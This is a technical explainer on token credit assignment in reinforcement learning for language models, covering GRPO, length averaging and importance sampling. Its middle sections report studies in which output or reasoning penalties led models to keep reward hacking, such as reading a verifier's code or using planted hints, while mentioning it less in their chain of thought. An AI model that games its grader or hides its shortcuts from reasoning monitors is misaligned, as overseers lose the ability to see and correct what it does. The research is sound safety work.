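A model that learned only from its mistakes solved almost as many problems on the first attempt as one trained with GRPO, and its answers stayed more varied. Training only on right answers reduced variety so much that the model solved fewer problems, given 256 attempts at each, than it had before training.

This difference is surprising because the two methods have the same average update when the samples are fresh. They are REINFORCE with baselines of 0 and 1.

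The difference that Zhu and colleagues found must therefore have another cause, such as noise in finite batches, step size, sample reuse, or how the program averages over tokens and answers.

Gradient noise can differ greatly between training only on successes and training only on failures. Suppose a model chooses among 100 equally likely tokens and only one is right. A success identifies the right token, while a failure rules out one wrong token and raises the probabilities of the other 99 equally. The noise scale is 99 with only successes and about 9,900 with only failures. With two candidate tokens, failures are no longer noisier, because lowering the probability of one token raises the probability of the other by the same amount.

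*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results from repeating the experiment with three other models. Training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on only right or only wrong answers improved the training reward, but using both worked better. For a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, either kind alone damaged its reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter general model made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text when trained only on wrong answers, and it learned to guess without reasoning when trained only on right ones.

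Tang and colleagues also changed the coefficients of likely and unlikely tokens separately. Penalizing likely tokens more strongly raised the model's entropy, while penalizing unlikely ones more strongly lowered it. The same thing happens in the sentence-opening example, where penalizing "So" raises the entropy from 0.82 to 0.85 and penalizing "However" lowers it to 0.78.

A wrong answer can also contain a lot of good reasoning, which a shared negative coefficient penalizes along with the errors. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate 19,000 long solutions with wrong final answers. The model then scored 31.67 points higher on AIME 2024 than the standard instruction-tuned version, although training on correct solutions worked even better. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn much more from near misses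 than from random mistakes, and trains a separate model to write plausible wrong answers.

### What the size of an update implies about credit

The average push on a token's logit, $p_v A(h,v)$, can also be written as

$$p_v(1-p_v)\,\big(Q(h,v) - Q(h,\text{not } v)\big),$$

where $Q(h,\text{not } v)$ is the expected reward when the model draws any other token at this prefix. With rewards between 0 and 1, the difference in brackets can't exceed 1 in size, so the average push can't exceed $p_v(1-p_v)$.

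A choice the model is nearly certain about will therefore move its own logits very little on average. At a probability of 0.99, the limit on this average is 0.0099. But the token may still be essential, like the "68" in "23+45=68".

A large score is also an unreliable sign of importance. For the greeting, $p_v(1-p_v)$ has its highest possible value, 0.25, but the difference in expected reward is zero. We can calculate $p_v(1-p_v)$ from the model's own probabilities, but to estimate the difference in expected reward we need evidence about how answers turn out when the model makes another choice at the same prefix.

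## How a reward on the answer reaches the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. Developers sometimes want to penalize something in the final answer, such as an unwanted phrase, while leaving the reasoning alone, because people read the reasoning to check what the model is doing. This is difficult when all tokens share one coefficient, since a penalty computed only on the final answer also multiplies the scores of the reasoning tokens.

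### Multiplying out the two blocks

So far, "answer" has mostly meant everything the model writes. Here we need to split it into the reasoning and the final answer. Let $S_z$ be the sum of the token scores in the reasoning and $S_a$ the sum in the final answer. Let $R$ be the task reward and $P$ a penalty, which is zero or negative and depends only on the final answer. The update is then

$$(R + P)(S_z + S_a) = R\,S_z + R\,S_a + P\,S_z + P\,S_a.$$

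The developers intended the last term, $P\,S_a$. The cross-term $P\,S_z$ makes the reasoning less probable whenever the final answer that follows it is penalized.

The cross-term and $R\,S_z$ arise in the same way, and both belong to the exact gradient of the expected total reward. Without $R\,S_z$, a reward for correct final answers would give no direct credit to the reasoning that led to them. Gradient ascent reduces penalties partly by making the model write reasoning that leads to fewer penalized answers.

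Reasoning that has no effect on the penalty gets no credit from the cross-term on average, just as the greeting got none from the task reward. The same is true of reasoning that comes after the penalized text, for example in a later turn of a conversation, because the penalty is already fixed by then.

### Two routes from the final answer to the reasoning

In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025), Drori, Marks and colleagues use this decomposition to identify two ways a penalty on the output can change the reasoning, an effect they call feedback spillover.

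The first route exists because the final answer depends on the reasoning before it. If using a word in the reasoning makes the same word more likely in the final answer, the cross-term discourages using that word in the reasoning. The second route exists because the same parameters produce both blocks. Even without the cross-term, $P\,S_a$ changes those parameters, so a model that learns to avoid a word in its final answers may start avoiding it everywhere.

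The paper proposes a remedy for each route. "Reward targeting" drops the cross-term, so the coefficient is $R$ for reasoning tokens and $R + P$ for final-answer tokens. "Mind and face" uses two models with no shared parameters, one to write the reasoning and the other to write the final answer.

Two small policies show why each remedy blocks only one route. Each policy uses the word "detector" in its reasoning with probability 0.5, then chooses whether to use it in the final answer, where using it incurs a penalty of 1.

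- In the copying policy, each choice has its own logit. The final answer contains the word with probability 0.8 if the reasoning did, and 0.2 otherwise.
- In the shared-logit policy, the two choices are independent, each with probability 0.5, but one logit controls both.

The table shows the average push from the penalty on the logit for using the word in the reasoning.

| Training | Copying policy | Shared-logit policy |
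|---|---|---|
| No remedy | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Cross-term dropped | 0 | −0.25 |
| Separate models | −0.15 | 0 |
| Both remedies | 0 | 0 |

Under the copying policy, 40% of samples have the word in the reasoning and a penalized answer, and another 10% have a penalized answer without the word in the reasoning. The average push is therefore −0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.15. Using separate models for the reasoning and the answer doesn't change this, because the first model still receives the penalty for what the second one writes.

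In the shared-logit policy, the cross-term averages to zero because the reasoning does not affect the final answer. The average gradient of −0.25 comes entirely from the final answer's own term. One step with a learning rate of 1 lowers the word's probability from 0.5 to about 0.44 in both the reasoning and the final answer.

### Gradients add up, but their effects on behavior don't

Splitting the gradient into one term per token can suggest that each term changes only its own token. In a real network, it doesn't. If the program takes a small step of size $\eta$ along the term for token $i$, which has coefficient $c_i$ and score $s_i$, the log-probability of another token $j$ changes by about

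$$\eta\,c_i\,(s_i \cdot s_j).$$

This is zero only if the two scores are perpendicular in parameter space. Separate logits guarantee that, but experiments by Yang and colleagues showed that shared parameters don't.

Shared parameters therefore limit any scheme for crediting tokens. Setting a token's coefficient to zero removes its term from the sum, but the other terms may still change the token's probability. For the same reason, masking a tool's output doesn't keep the model's predictions of that output fixed.

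Even when every token receives the right credit on average, shared parameters can raise the probability of a token that has no effect on the reward. In the three-token policy, the greeting's average credit is zero, and so is the average push on its logit. But if one parameter served as the logit for both the greeting and the plan, the push of 0.15 towards plan A would also be a push towards "So". A step with a learning rate of 1 would then raise the probability of "So" from 0.5 to about 0.54.

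The effects of all the terms on a given token add up for very small steps, but generally not over the course of training. Suppose a word appears in the final answer only if the reasoning contains it and the final answer then repeats it, each with probability 0.5, so that 25% of final answers contain it. Halving either probability alone lowers this share by 12.5 percentage points, but halving both lowers it by 18.75 points, less than the 25 points that the separate reductions add up to. There may therefore be no unique way to divide a change in behavior between the reasoning's term and the final answer's.

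### Penalties on the output in three environments

Drori and colleagues tested for spillover in three environments, with models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. The training reward was the task reward plus a penalty on the output. They also measured the reasoning with the same check but left the result out of the reward. All their figures are averages over ten runs.

In the first environment, a model had to solve a puzzle and submit its solution to a checking program through a terminal. The solution was random, so the only reliable way to get it was to read the program's code. One version penalized the word "verifier" in the output, and another penalized output that a second language model judged to be about reading the code. With either penalty, the model still nearly always submitted the correct solution, but its reasoning mentioned reading the code less often. The two remedies together removed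 the spillover completely and kept the training reward high.

In the second environment, the model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial and was penalized for writing the fully expanded derivative in its output. The expanded derivative disappeared from the reasoning too. With both remedies, most of it came back to the reasoning, and the training reward was the same.

The results were less encouraging in the third environment, where the model answered questions whose correct answers were random but came with a hint, such as a remark that a professor had named the answer. Mentioning the hint incurred a penalty. Without remedies, the model kept using the hint but mentioned it much less in its reasoning. With either remedy, the model kept mentioning the hint in its reasoning, but the training reward was lower, and with both remedies it was close to zero. Because that reward is the sum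 of a task reward and a penalty, a low total could mean that the model stopped answering correctly, that it kept incurring the penalty, or both.

Dropping the cross-term probably has a drawback, because the remaining update is no longer the gradient of the total reward. The model has to learn to avoid the penalty in its final answer without help from the reasoning before it, which may be hard if the reasoning makes the penalized text very likely. Using separate models has a different drawback, because what one model learns no longer carries over to the other. In earlier experiments by the same group, using two models sometimes preserved a penalized word in the reasoning, but results varied a lot between runs.

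Drori and colleagues consider their results strong evidence that training on outputs generally causes spillover. The derivation does apply generally, since it doesn't depend on these tasks. But the size of the effect depends on how closely the final answer follows the reasoning and how much the two blocks' scores overlap. We can't tell from three purpose-built environments how large it is in the training of a commercial model.

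### A penalty on the reasoning itself

A penalty computed on the reasoning affects it more directly. In the copying policy, a penalty of 1 for using "detector" in the reasoning would give an average push of −0.25 instead of −0.15, and the push would be the same if the final answer did not depend on the reasoning. Neither remedy would help, because the penalty would be part of the reasoning's own reward.

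*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means satisfying the grader without doing the task as intended. The run was small and not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures for the run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

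During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. So the penalty reduced talk about shortcuts without reducing their use. We would expect this if the penalty mostly lowered the probability of the tokens that mention a shortcut, while the tokens that carry it out still received the task reward.

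Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grader. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the direct penalty caused the drop. If that run still penalized shortcuts in the output, as seems likely, it is also some evidence against large spillover, because both routes would have been open. A single pair of runs doesn't refute Drori and colleagues, but it suggests that the indirect effect can be much weaker than the direct one.

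### Does a shared coefficient stamp in useless habits?

If training can remove words that nobody meant to penalize from the reasoning, it might also add words that don't help. B. F. Skinner reported in 1948 that pigeons fed at regular intervals, whatever they did, developed odd rituals, apparently because they repeated what they happened to be doing when the food came. A shared coefficient might have a similar effect, because it reinforces whatever a model happened to write before a correct final answer.

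The probability of a greeting can drift even when its average credit is zero. If the random changes to the greeting's logit from groups of four kept their standard deviation of 0.11 for 100 updates with a learning rate of 1, the logit would typically end up about 1.1 away from zero, which gives one of the two greetings a probability of 75%. Chance would decide which one, and the reward wouldn't correct the drift. Groups of 16 would reduce the typical drift to about 0.6, or a probability of 65%.

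The word "wait" is a good test case. Reasoning models often write it before going back over a step. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote it more often as training went on, which led to reports of an "aha moment" in which the model learned to reconsider. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) sets out three accounts of what reinforcement learning might do to such a word.

- Their main hypothesis is that training rewards "wait" for leading to a useful move, such as rechecking a step. The word then spreads and its link to actual errors weakens.
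- In the honest-report account, the model gets better at detecting errors, and "wait" reports them.
- In the ritual account, noisy credit assignment stamps in a word that does nothing. Inserting or deleting it should then make no difference, and such words should be rarer when training uses larger groups.

All tokens in a sample share its coefficient, so a single successful sample reinforces "wait" wherever it occurs, even where there was no error. This is the explanation given for the main hypothesis, but on average the word's own term gives it credit only at prefixes where writing it helps. Shared parameters explain more convincingly how the habit spreads, since raising the probability of "wait" after a mistake probably also raises it after similar steps that were correct.

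The researchers counted how often "wait" appeared in solutions to competition problems, using 96 checkpoints (saved copies of models at different points in training) and a larger set of finished models. One series of checkpoints covered OLMo-3, an openly documented 7-billion-parameter model, from pre-training to the end of reinforcement learning. The table gives some of the rates per 1,000 tokens.

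| Model and training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, mid-training on data that included reasoning | 0.04 | 4.03 |
| OLMo-3, reinforcement learning from the base model | 5.07 | 12.68 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | below 0.01 | 3.25 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 0 | below 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning (General-Reasoner) | below 0.01 | 0.29 |

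Models nearly always got the word "wait" from their training data rather than from reinforcement learning. In 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from a base model that didn't use the word, its frequency stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens in all but one, General-Reasoner on Qwen3-4B. Accuracy across the 18 runs still rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, so the models didn't need the word to improve. Of 14 models that started without the word and were trained on written reasoning, 13 adopted it.

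This is unsurprising, because the average push on the logit of a token with probability $p$ is at most $p(1-p)$. If a model writes "wait" one time in a million, the average push on that word's logit is at most about 0.000001, however useful the word would be. Random pushes on such a rare word are also tiny, so drift is no better at creating a new habit. Shared parameters could still raise the word's probability indirectly, but in these runs they rarely did.

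The base model already used the word "wait", and whether training made it more or less frequent depended on the method. Starting from the same OLMo-3 base, the developers' own method had raised its frequency to 1.58 times the base's rate after 400 steps. Kou and colleagues' version of GRPO, which had no penalty for drift from a reference model, lowered it to 0.81 times the base's rate.

They also planted the habit deliberately, by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on 512 correct solutions in which sentences opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO training, its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word didn't appear once in about three million sampled tokens. The word also almost disappeared when they used only 64 solutions to plant it, and when they allowed longer answers to check that the length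 limit wasn't responsible.

The disappearance of "Wait," suggests that a shared coefficient doesn't preserve everything successful answers contain. Many successful answers early in training must have contained the word, and each of those answers made it more probable. Random drift probably doesn't explain the loss, because the word disappeared in all three versions of the experiment. Either using it lowered the chance of success, or updates to other tokens removed it through the shared parameters.

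In OLMo-3, where "wait" became more common, it also became a better signal of errors, contrary to the main hypothesis. The researchers gave the model partial solutions with or without an inserted arithmetic error. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" within two sentences in 47.1% of the cases with an error and 19.9% of those without. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%, so it also wrote the word more often when nothing was wrong.

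A word can signal errors without helping to correct them, so testing the ritual account also requires measuring what the word causes. Kou and colleagues inserted "Wait," after correct steps and compared the result with inserting "Next,". According to one automated judge, the trained OLMo-3 model was about 15 percentage points more likely to revise the step after "Wait," than after "Next,". A second judge put the difference at 5.4 points, and a check that didn't rely on judges was too inaccurate to use. The researchers call the test inconclusive. They also planned to test the prediction that larger groups leave fewer rituals by training with groups of different sizes, but they didn't run that experiment.

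## Averaging over length and reusing older samples

The training step described so far adds up an answer's token scores and uses answers that the current model has just written. Many training programs instead divide the sum by the answer's length and keep updating the model on answers that an earlier version wrote. Both changes alter the average update, so the earlier results about each token's average contribution hold only approximately, if at all.

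### Dividing by the number of tokens

In its original form, GRPO averages the token terms within each answer and then averages over the answers in the group. Before that second step, an answer with $T$ tokens, coefficient $c$ and token scores $s_1, \dots, s_T$ contributes

$$\frac{c}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t.$$

Suppose two wrong answers to a question have the same coefficient, −0.5, but one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000. GRPO multiplies each token score by −0.005 in the short answer and by −0.0005 in the long one, so each token in the long answer gets a tenth of the penalty.

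*ARLArena* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, describes four ways of combining the terms. The table applies them to these two answers, which belong to a group of four answers totaling 2,200 tokens. The figures include every division the program makes.

| Rule | Each token of the 100-token answer | Each token of the 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum within each answer, average over answers | −0.125 | −0.125 |
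| The same, divided by a constant (here 1,000) | −0.000125 | −0.000125 |
| Average over all tokens in the batch | −0.00023 | −0.00023 |
| Average within each answer, then over answers | −0.00125 | −0.000125 |

Dividing by a constant changes only the size of the step, which can be offset by adjusting the learning rate. DAPO averages over all tokens in the batch, which also gives the tokens of the two answers equal weight, but the divisor changes from batch to batch, so a batch of long answers gets a smaller step. Only GRPO's original rule gives the tokens of the two answers different weights.

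By the log-derivative identity, dividing by length with the raw reward gives the gradient of the expected $R/T$, the reward per token, instead of the expected reward.

A baseline no longer leaves the average update unchanged, because the length it is divided by depends on tokens that the model hasn't drawn yet. With a fixed baseline $b$, the update follows the gradient of the expected $(R-b)/T$. If $b$ is 0.6, the four possible outcomes have these values:

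| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.004 | +0.0004 |
| Wrong | −0.006 | −0.0006 |

A model can raise this average by making its right answers shorter and its wrong answers longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this criticism of GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.

Length averaging favors longer answers in some situations but not others. Suppose a model begins by choosing between a 100-token approach and a 1,000-token one, and both succeed 60% of the time. The average of $(R-0.6)/T$ is zero for each, so length averaging creates no preference between them. But if the model has written 99 tokens and can no longer be right, stopping now gives a coefficient of −0.006, while continuing to 1,000 tokens gives −0.0006, so the average update favors continuing. With the plain sum, the coefficient is −0.6 either way, so the update favors neither.

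### Dr. GRPO and the evidence on length

Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected method called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which drops the division by length and the division by the group's standard deviation. An implementation can divide by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of by the answer's length.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems with each method. Answers grew longer under both as rewards rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after the gains in reward had slowed. On test problems, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were much shorter than the GRPO model's, and it was about as accurate. Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length averaging, though it is hard to see why dividing by the standard deviation would lengthen wrong answers in particular.

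Liu and colleagues argue that length averaging may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training. Many people took this growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason more deeply. They found the same bias in all five open-source implementations of PPO that they examined, even though PPO's formula doesn't divide by length. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pre-training, where it is harmless because every training sequence has the same length.

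Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team ran a more controlled comparison in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 4,096 mathematics problems, with 1,024 answers per update and only one update per batch. When they added length averaging to their basic method, training remained stable but accuracy on 90 competition problems was lower. We would expect this from a method that optimizes something close to, but not quite, the expected reward.

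### The case for averaging

The main argument for averaging is that it reduces noise. The variance of an answer's summed score grows roughly in proportion to its length, so long answers contribute most of the noise in a plain sum. With one answer of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, the long one accounts for about 91% of the variance. *VL Norm* describes this variance as a more fundamental problem than the bias, although it also shows that GRPO's and DAPO's rules are biased and Dr. GRPO's is not.

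Statisticians combine independent measurements of the same quantity by weighting each one in inverse proportion to its variance. Dividing by length would do this if short and long answers were measurements of the same quantity. But they often contain different choices and have different chances of success, so giving long answers less weight also changes which choices the training favors.

Averaging over all tokens can also change the balance between right and wrong answers. Suppose a batch contains a right answer of 100 tokens with a coefficient of +0.5 and a wrong one of 1,000 tokens with −0.5. The coefficients cancel if each answer counts once, but their average over all 1,100 tokens is −0.41. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) describes this dependence on length as a bias of token averaging. It also criticizes averaging within each answer, because that gives every answer equal weight regardless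 of its length.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a large effect in *FlashREINFORCE*, which samples one answer per question and uses the average reward of the whole batch as the baseline. They continued training a 7-billion-parameter model from the same checkpoint under each of two rules for about 150 updates.

| | Average reward | Average length in tokens | Answers that hit the length limit |
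|---|---|---|---|
| At the checkpoint | 0.430 | 2,573 | 18.8% |
| Averaging within each answer | 0.477 | 2,518 | 17.2% |
| Averaging over all tokens | 0.403 | 3,947 | 45.3% |

In these runs, averaging within each answer kept the answers short, while Liu and colleagues found that it made wrong answers longer. A surplus of negative coefficients should be harmless on average, because token scores average to zero. The damage probably came from noise in finite batches or from the way the optimizer handles that noise. We can't tell which from a single pair of runs, but they do show that a rule closer to the true gradient can train worse.

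### Answers from an older model

Generating answers is slow, so developers often sample a large batch, split it into smaller ones and update the model after each. From the second update on, the samples are off-policy, because an older version of the model generated them. Even the first update can be slightly off-policy, because sampling and training usually run on different software, and small numerical differences give the same token slightly different probabilities.

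Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each sample by its importance ratio, which is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Suppose training has raised the probability of plan A in the three-token policy from 0.5 to 0.6. The old samples contain too few answers with plan A, so each of these counts 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times, and each answer with plan B counts 0.8 times. The weighted average reward is

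$$0.5 \times 1.2 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.66,$$

which is exactly the expected reward of the new policy.

For a whole answer, the ratio is a product. If $\mu$ is the model that wrote the answer and $r_t$ is the importance ratio of token $t$ given its prefix, then

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = r_1 r_2 \cdots r_T.$$

The logarithm of this ratio is a sum over tokens, but the correction multiplies the update by the ratio itself, which is a product over tokens. This product can become very large even if each token's probability has barely changed. The table shows the product when every token's ratio is 1.01, alongside the approximation $1 + 0.01\,T$, which adds up the changes instead of multiplying the ratios.

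| Tokens | Product of the ratios | First-order sum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.105 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 11 |

In practice, per-token ratios lie on both sides of 1, so they partly cancel when multiplied. In *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*, Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured the logarithm of the whole-sequence ratio for 217,454 answers and found that its standard deviation was about 0.03 times the square root of the length. One standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about 2.6 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and about 21 for one of 10,000.

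Such a spread wastes most of the samples. If the token ratios are independent, this measurement implies that the whole-sequence ratio has a variance of about 1.5 at 1,000 tokens and about 10,000 at 10,000 tokens. A common rule of thumb divides the number of weighted samples by one plus this variance to estimate how many fresh samples they are worth. By this rule, 100 weighted samples are worth about 40 fresh ones at 1,000 tokens and almost none at 10,000, because a few answers with enormous ratios dominate the average.

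### Replacing the product with a sum

GRPO and PPO avoid the product by giving each token its own ratio. In the stability study, Zheng and colleagues derive this token-level objective as a first-order approximation. Write each ratio as $r_t = 1 + \delta_t$. If the $\delta_t$ are small enough, we can ignore the products between them:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t.$$

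The model that wrote the answer is fixed, so only the numerator of each ratio depends on the parameters, and the log-derivative identity gives $\nabla r_t = r_t s_t$. Multiplying both sides by the reward and differentiating gives

$$R\,(r_1 r_2 \cdots r_T)\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t \;\approx\; R\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\,s_t.$$

The left-hand side is the exact correction and the right-hand side is the token-level update. If the two models are identical, every ratio is 1 and both sides reduce to the reward times the plain sum of token scores. The approximation therefore gives the exact gradient at that point, and it gets worse as the models move apart. Even when each token's probability changes little, the approximation can be inaccurate if those changes add up to a large effect over the whole answer.

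### Three ratios compared

The prefix ratio is a third option, between the single-token ratio and the whole-sequence ratio. For token $t$, it is the product of the ratios of all tokens up to and including $t$.

| Ratio | Formula for token $t$ | What it corrects | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token | $r_t$ | The probability of this token at this prefix | Biased | Low |
| Prefix | $r_1 \cdots r_t$ | The probability of reaching the prefix and of choosing the token | None if the coefficient is the current token advantage | Grows along the answer |
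| Whole-sequence | $r_1 \cdots r_T$ | The probability of the complete answer | None | Highest |

The three-token policy shows where they differ. In the first case below, training has raised plan A's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 since the model wrote the samples. In the second, the plans are still equally likely, but the probability of a right answer after plan B has risen from 0.3 to 0.95. Each figure below is the average push on one logit, without a baseline.

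| Case | Exact gradient | Single-token | Prefix | Whole-sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A now more likely: push on $w_A$ | 0.072 | 0.045 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Plan B now works better: push on $v$ | −0.0125 | +0.15 | +0.15 | −0.0125 |

In the first case, the single-token ratio for the final answer is 1 because the model answers just as it did before, so the update misses the fact that plan A has become more common. In the second, the prefix ratio fails too. Plan B has become the better plan, but the old samples still show it failing 70% of the time, and only the ratio of the last token reveals the improvement. The single-token and prefix updates therefore push towards the wrong plan. (The change in this example is far larger than one or two updates would normally cause.)

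Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) recommend the prefix ratio in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, arguing that the ratios of later tokens only add variance. They prove that the prefix ratio gives an unbiased gradient when the coefficient is the token advantage. But in training they use a shared coefficient computed from the final reward, which depends on the later tokens, so the proof doesn't cover their training method.

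It still did well in their experiments, where models solved competition problems using Python. A 14-billion-parameter model averaged 58.8, against 54.6 with GRPO. Most of this gain seems to come from the limits on the ratio, which widen along the answer. With fixed limits, the prefix ratio scored 55.7, almost the same as the 55.5 of GSPO, which uses one ratio for the whole answer.

Han and Hu show that the single-token ratio gives an unbiased gradient of a different objective. This objective evaluates the current model's choice of next token after prefixes that the old model generated, assuming the old model also finishes the answer. Improving this objective improves the expected reward as long as the two models are close enough.

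### Clipping, and GSPO's single ratio

Training programs also limit how much a reused sample can affect the update. GRPO does this by clipping, which drops a token's term from the update once its ratio has moved too far in the direction its coefficient favors. With a typical range of 0.2, this happens above 1.2 for a positive coefficient and below 0.8 for a negative one.

Limiting the ratios reduces variance but introduces its own bias. Suppose a greeting's probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, making its ratio 1.6 and the other greeting's 0.4. Weighted by these ratios, the two token scores average to zero, as they should. Capping the ratios at 1.2 changes the average to −0.04, so the baseline affects the average update. Han and Hu discuss this problem for truncation and clipping in general.

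In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, or GSPO, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) of the Qwen team replaced the token ratios with their geometric mean,

$$g = (r_1 r_2 \cdots r_T)^{1/T}.$$

If every token ratio is 1.01, $g$ is also 1.01, however long the answer is. GSPO multiplies every token score in the answer by $cg/T$ and clips whole answers instead of single tokens. The clipping range has to be much narrower, because averaging over the tokens keeps $g$ close to 1. In the GSPO experiments, the range extended from 0.0003 below 1 to 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO.

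Importance sampling is unbiased with a single sample, and averaging over many answers reduces the noise. The paper's argument that a single-token ratio can't correct a distribution because it uses only one sample from that distribution therefore isn't convincing. GSPO also has just one sample of each answer, and its geometric mean is not the exact correction for a whole answer. The objection to length averaging applies to GSPO too, since $cg/T$ still divides by length.

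GSPO worked better than GRPO in the Qwen team's experiments, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. The ratio $g$ may have little to do with this. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with GSPO's clipping, with and without its importance weights, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This is unsurprising, because $g$ is usually so close to 1 that multiplying by it has little effect.

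When whole answers are clipped, the type of limit affects whether short or long answers are clipped more. GSPO's upper limit of 1.0004 allows the whole-sequence ratio to reach about 1.04 for an answer of 100 tokens and about 55 for one of 10,000. Given the spread that Mao and colleagues measured, short answers exceed their limit much more often. A fixed limit on the whole-sequence ratio clips long answers more. Mao and colleagues let the limit on the log-ratio grow with the square root of the length, which made clipping nearly independent of length. Their 8-billion-parameter model then averaged 49.8 at its best checkpoint, compared with 47.0 for GSPO and 47.7 for GRPO. At 1.7 billion parameters, a fixed limit did slightly better than the square-root limit at its best checkpoint, 29.4 against 29.2.

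### When training collapses

The Qwen team's model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. This makes reused samples harder to correct, because a small change in the parameters can send a token to different experts and change its probability abruptly. In the GSPO paper, Zheng and colleagues report that after a single update, about 10% of the experts the model used for the same answer had changed. Routing replay addresses this by recording which experts the model used earlier and using them again during the update.

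The later stability study tested these problems separately and used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. Sampling ran at lower numerical precision than training to make the mismatch between the two programs deliberately large. The basic method corrected for this mismatch with single-token ratios. With one update per batch, it was the most stable method and performed best. Without the correction, training quickly collapsed, even though both programs had the same parameters at the time of sampling. Routing replay brought no improvement in this setting.

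The researchers then split larger batches into two, four or eight parts and updated the model after each one. Training now needed both clipping and routing replay. In the runs with two and four updates per batch, leaving out either one led to early collapse. With two updates per batch, replay worked better when it reused the experts that the training software had chosen, but with four or eight, it worked better with those that the sampling software had chosen.

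Zheng and colleagues conclude that only methods that keep the first-order approximation valid improve stability and performance. The results mostly fit this explanation, but training with length averaging remained stable even though it also breaks the approximation. All the tests of stale samples and missing corrections used mathematics problems and one 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, so we can't tell how easily a dense model would collapse under the same conditions.

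### How large the error can be

Two papers from 2026 give limits on the error from using single-token ratios. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that for any one answer, the whole-sequence update and the single-token update differ by at most

$$|c|\,(e^{D}-1)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|s_t\|, \qquad D = \sum_{t=1}^{T} |\log r_t|.$$

If every ratio is 1.01, the factor $e^D - 1$ is about 1.7 after 100 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000. The limit is usually pessimistic because it takes the absolute value of each log-ratio, so ratios above and below 1 can't cancel. It is also pessimistic because it adds up the lengths of the token scores, although the scores mostly cancel when summed.

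FlashREINFORCE's limit concerns the objective instead of the update for one answer. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the most probability that has moved between tokens at position $t$, over all prefixes, and let $A_{\max}$ be the largest possible size of a token advantage. The gap between the true expected reward and the objective that single-token ratios optimize is then at most

$$2A_{\max}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\Big)^2.$$

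If 0.001 of the probability has moved at every position, the limit is $0.02\,A_{\max}$ for 100 tokens and $2A_{\max}$ for 1,000, so a tenfold increase in length raises it a hundredfold. For rewards between 0 and 1, the limit for 1,000 tokens could be too large to guarantee anything.

Because the error depends on drift over the whole answer, Hu and colleagues discard an entire answer when its average drift is too high. Dropping only the tokens that have drifted would keep later tokens whose prefixes the current model might not write. They compared both approaches on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using the same measure of drift and the same threshold. Training was stable for 2,160 updates when they discarded whole answers, but collapsed by update 1,237 when they dropped individual tokens. In the collapsed run, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 51.9% to 26.3%.

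### What an importance ratio does not measure

With reused samples, GRPO multiplies the shared coefficient by a different importance ratio for each token, so the tokens of an answer have unequal coefficients. These differences don't assign credit, because the ratio compares a token's probability under two models and is computed without the reward.

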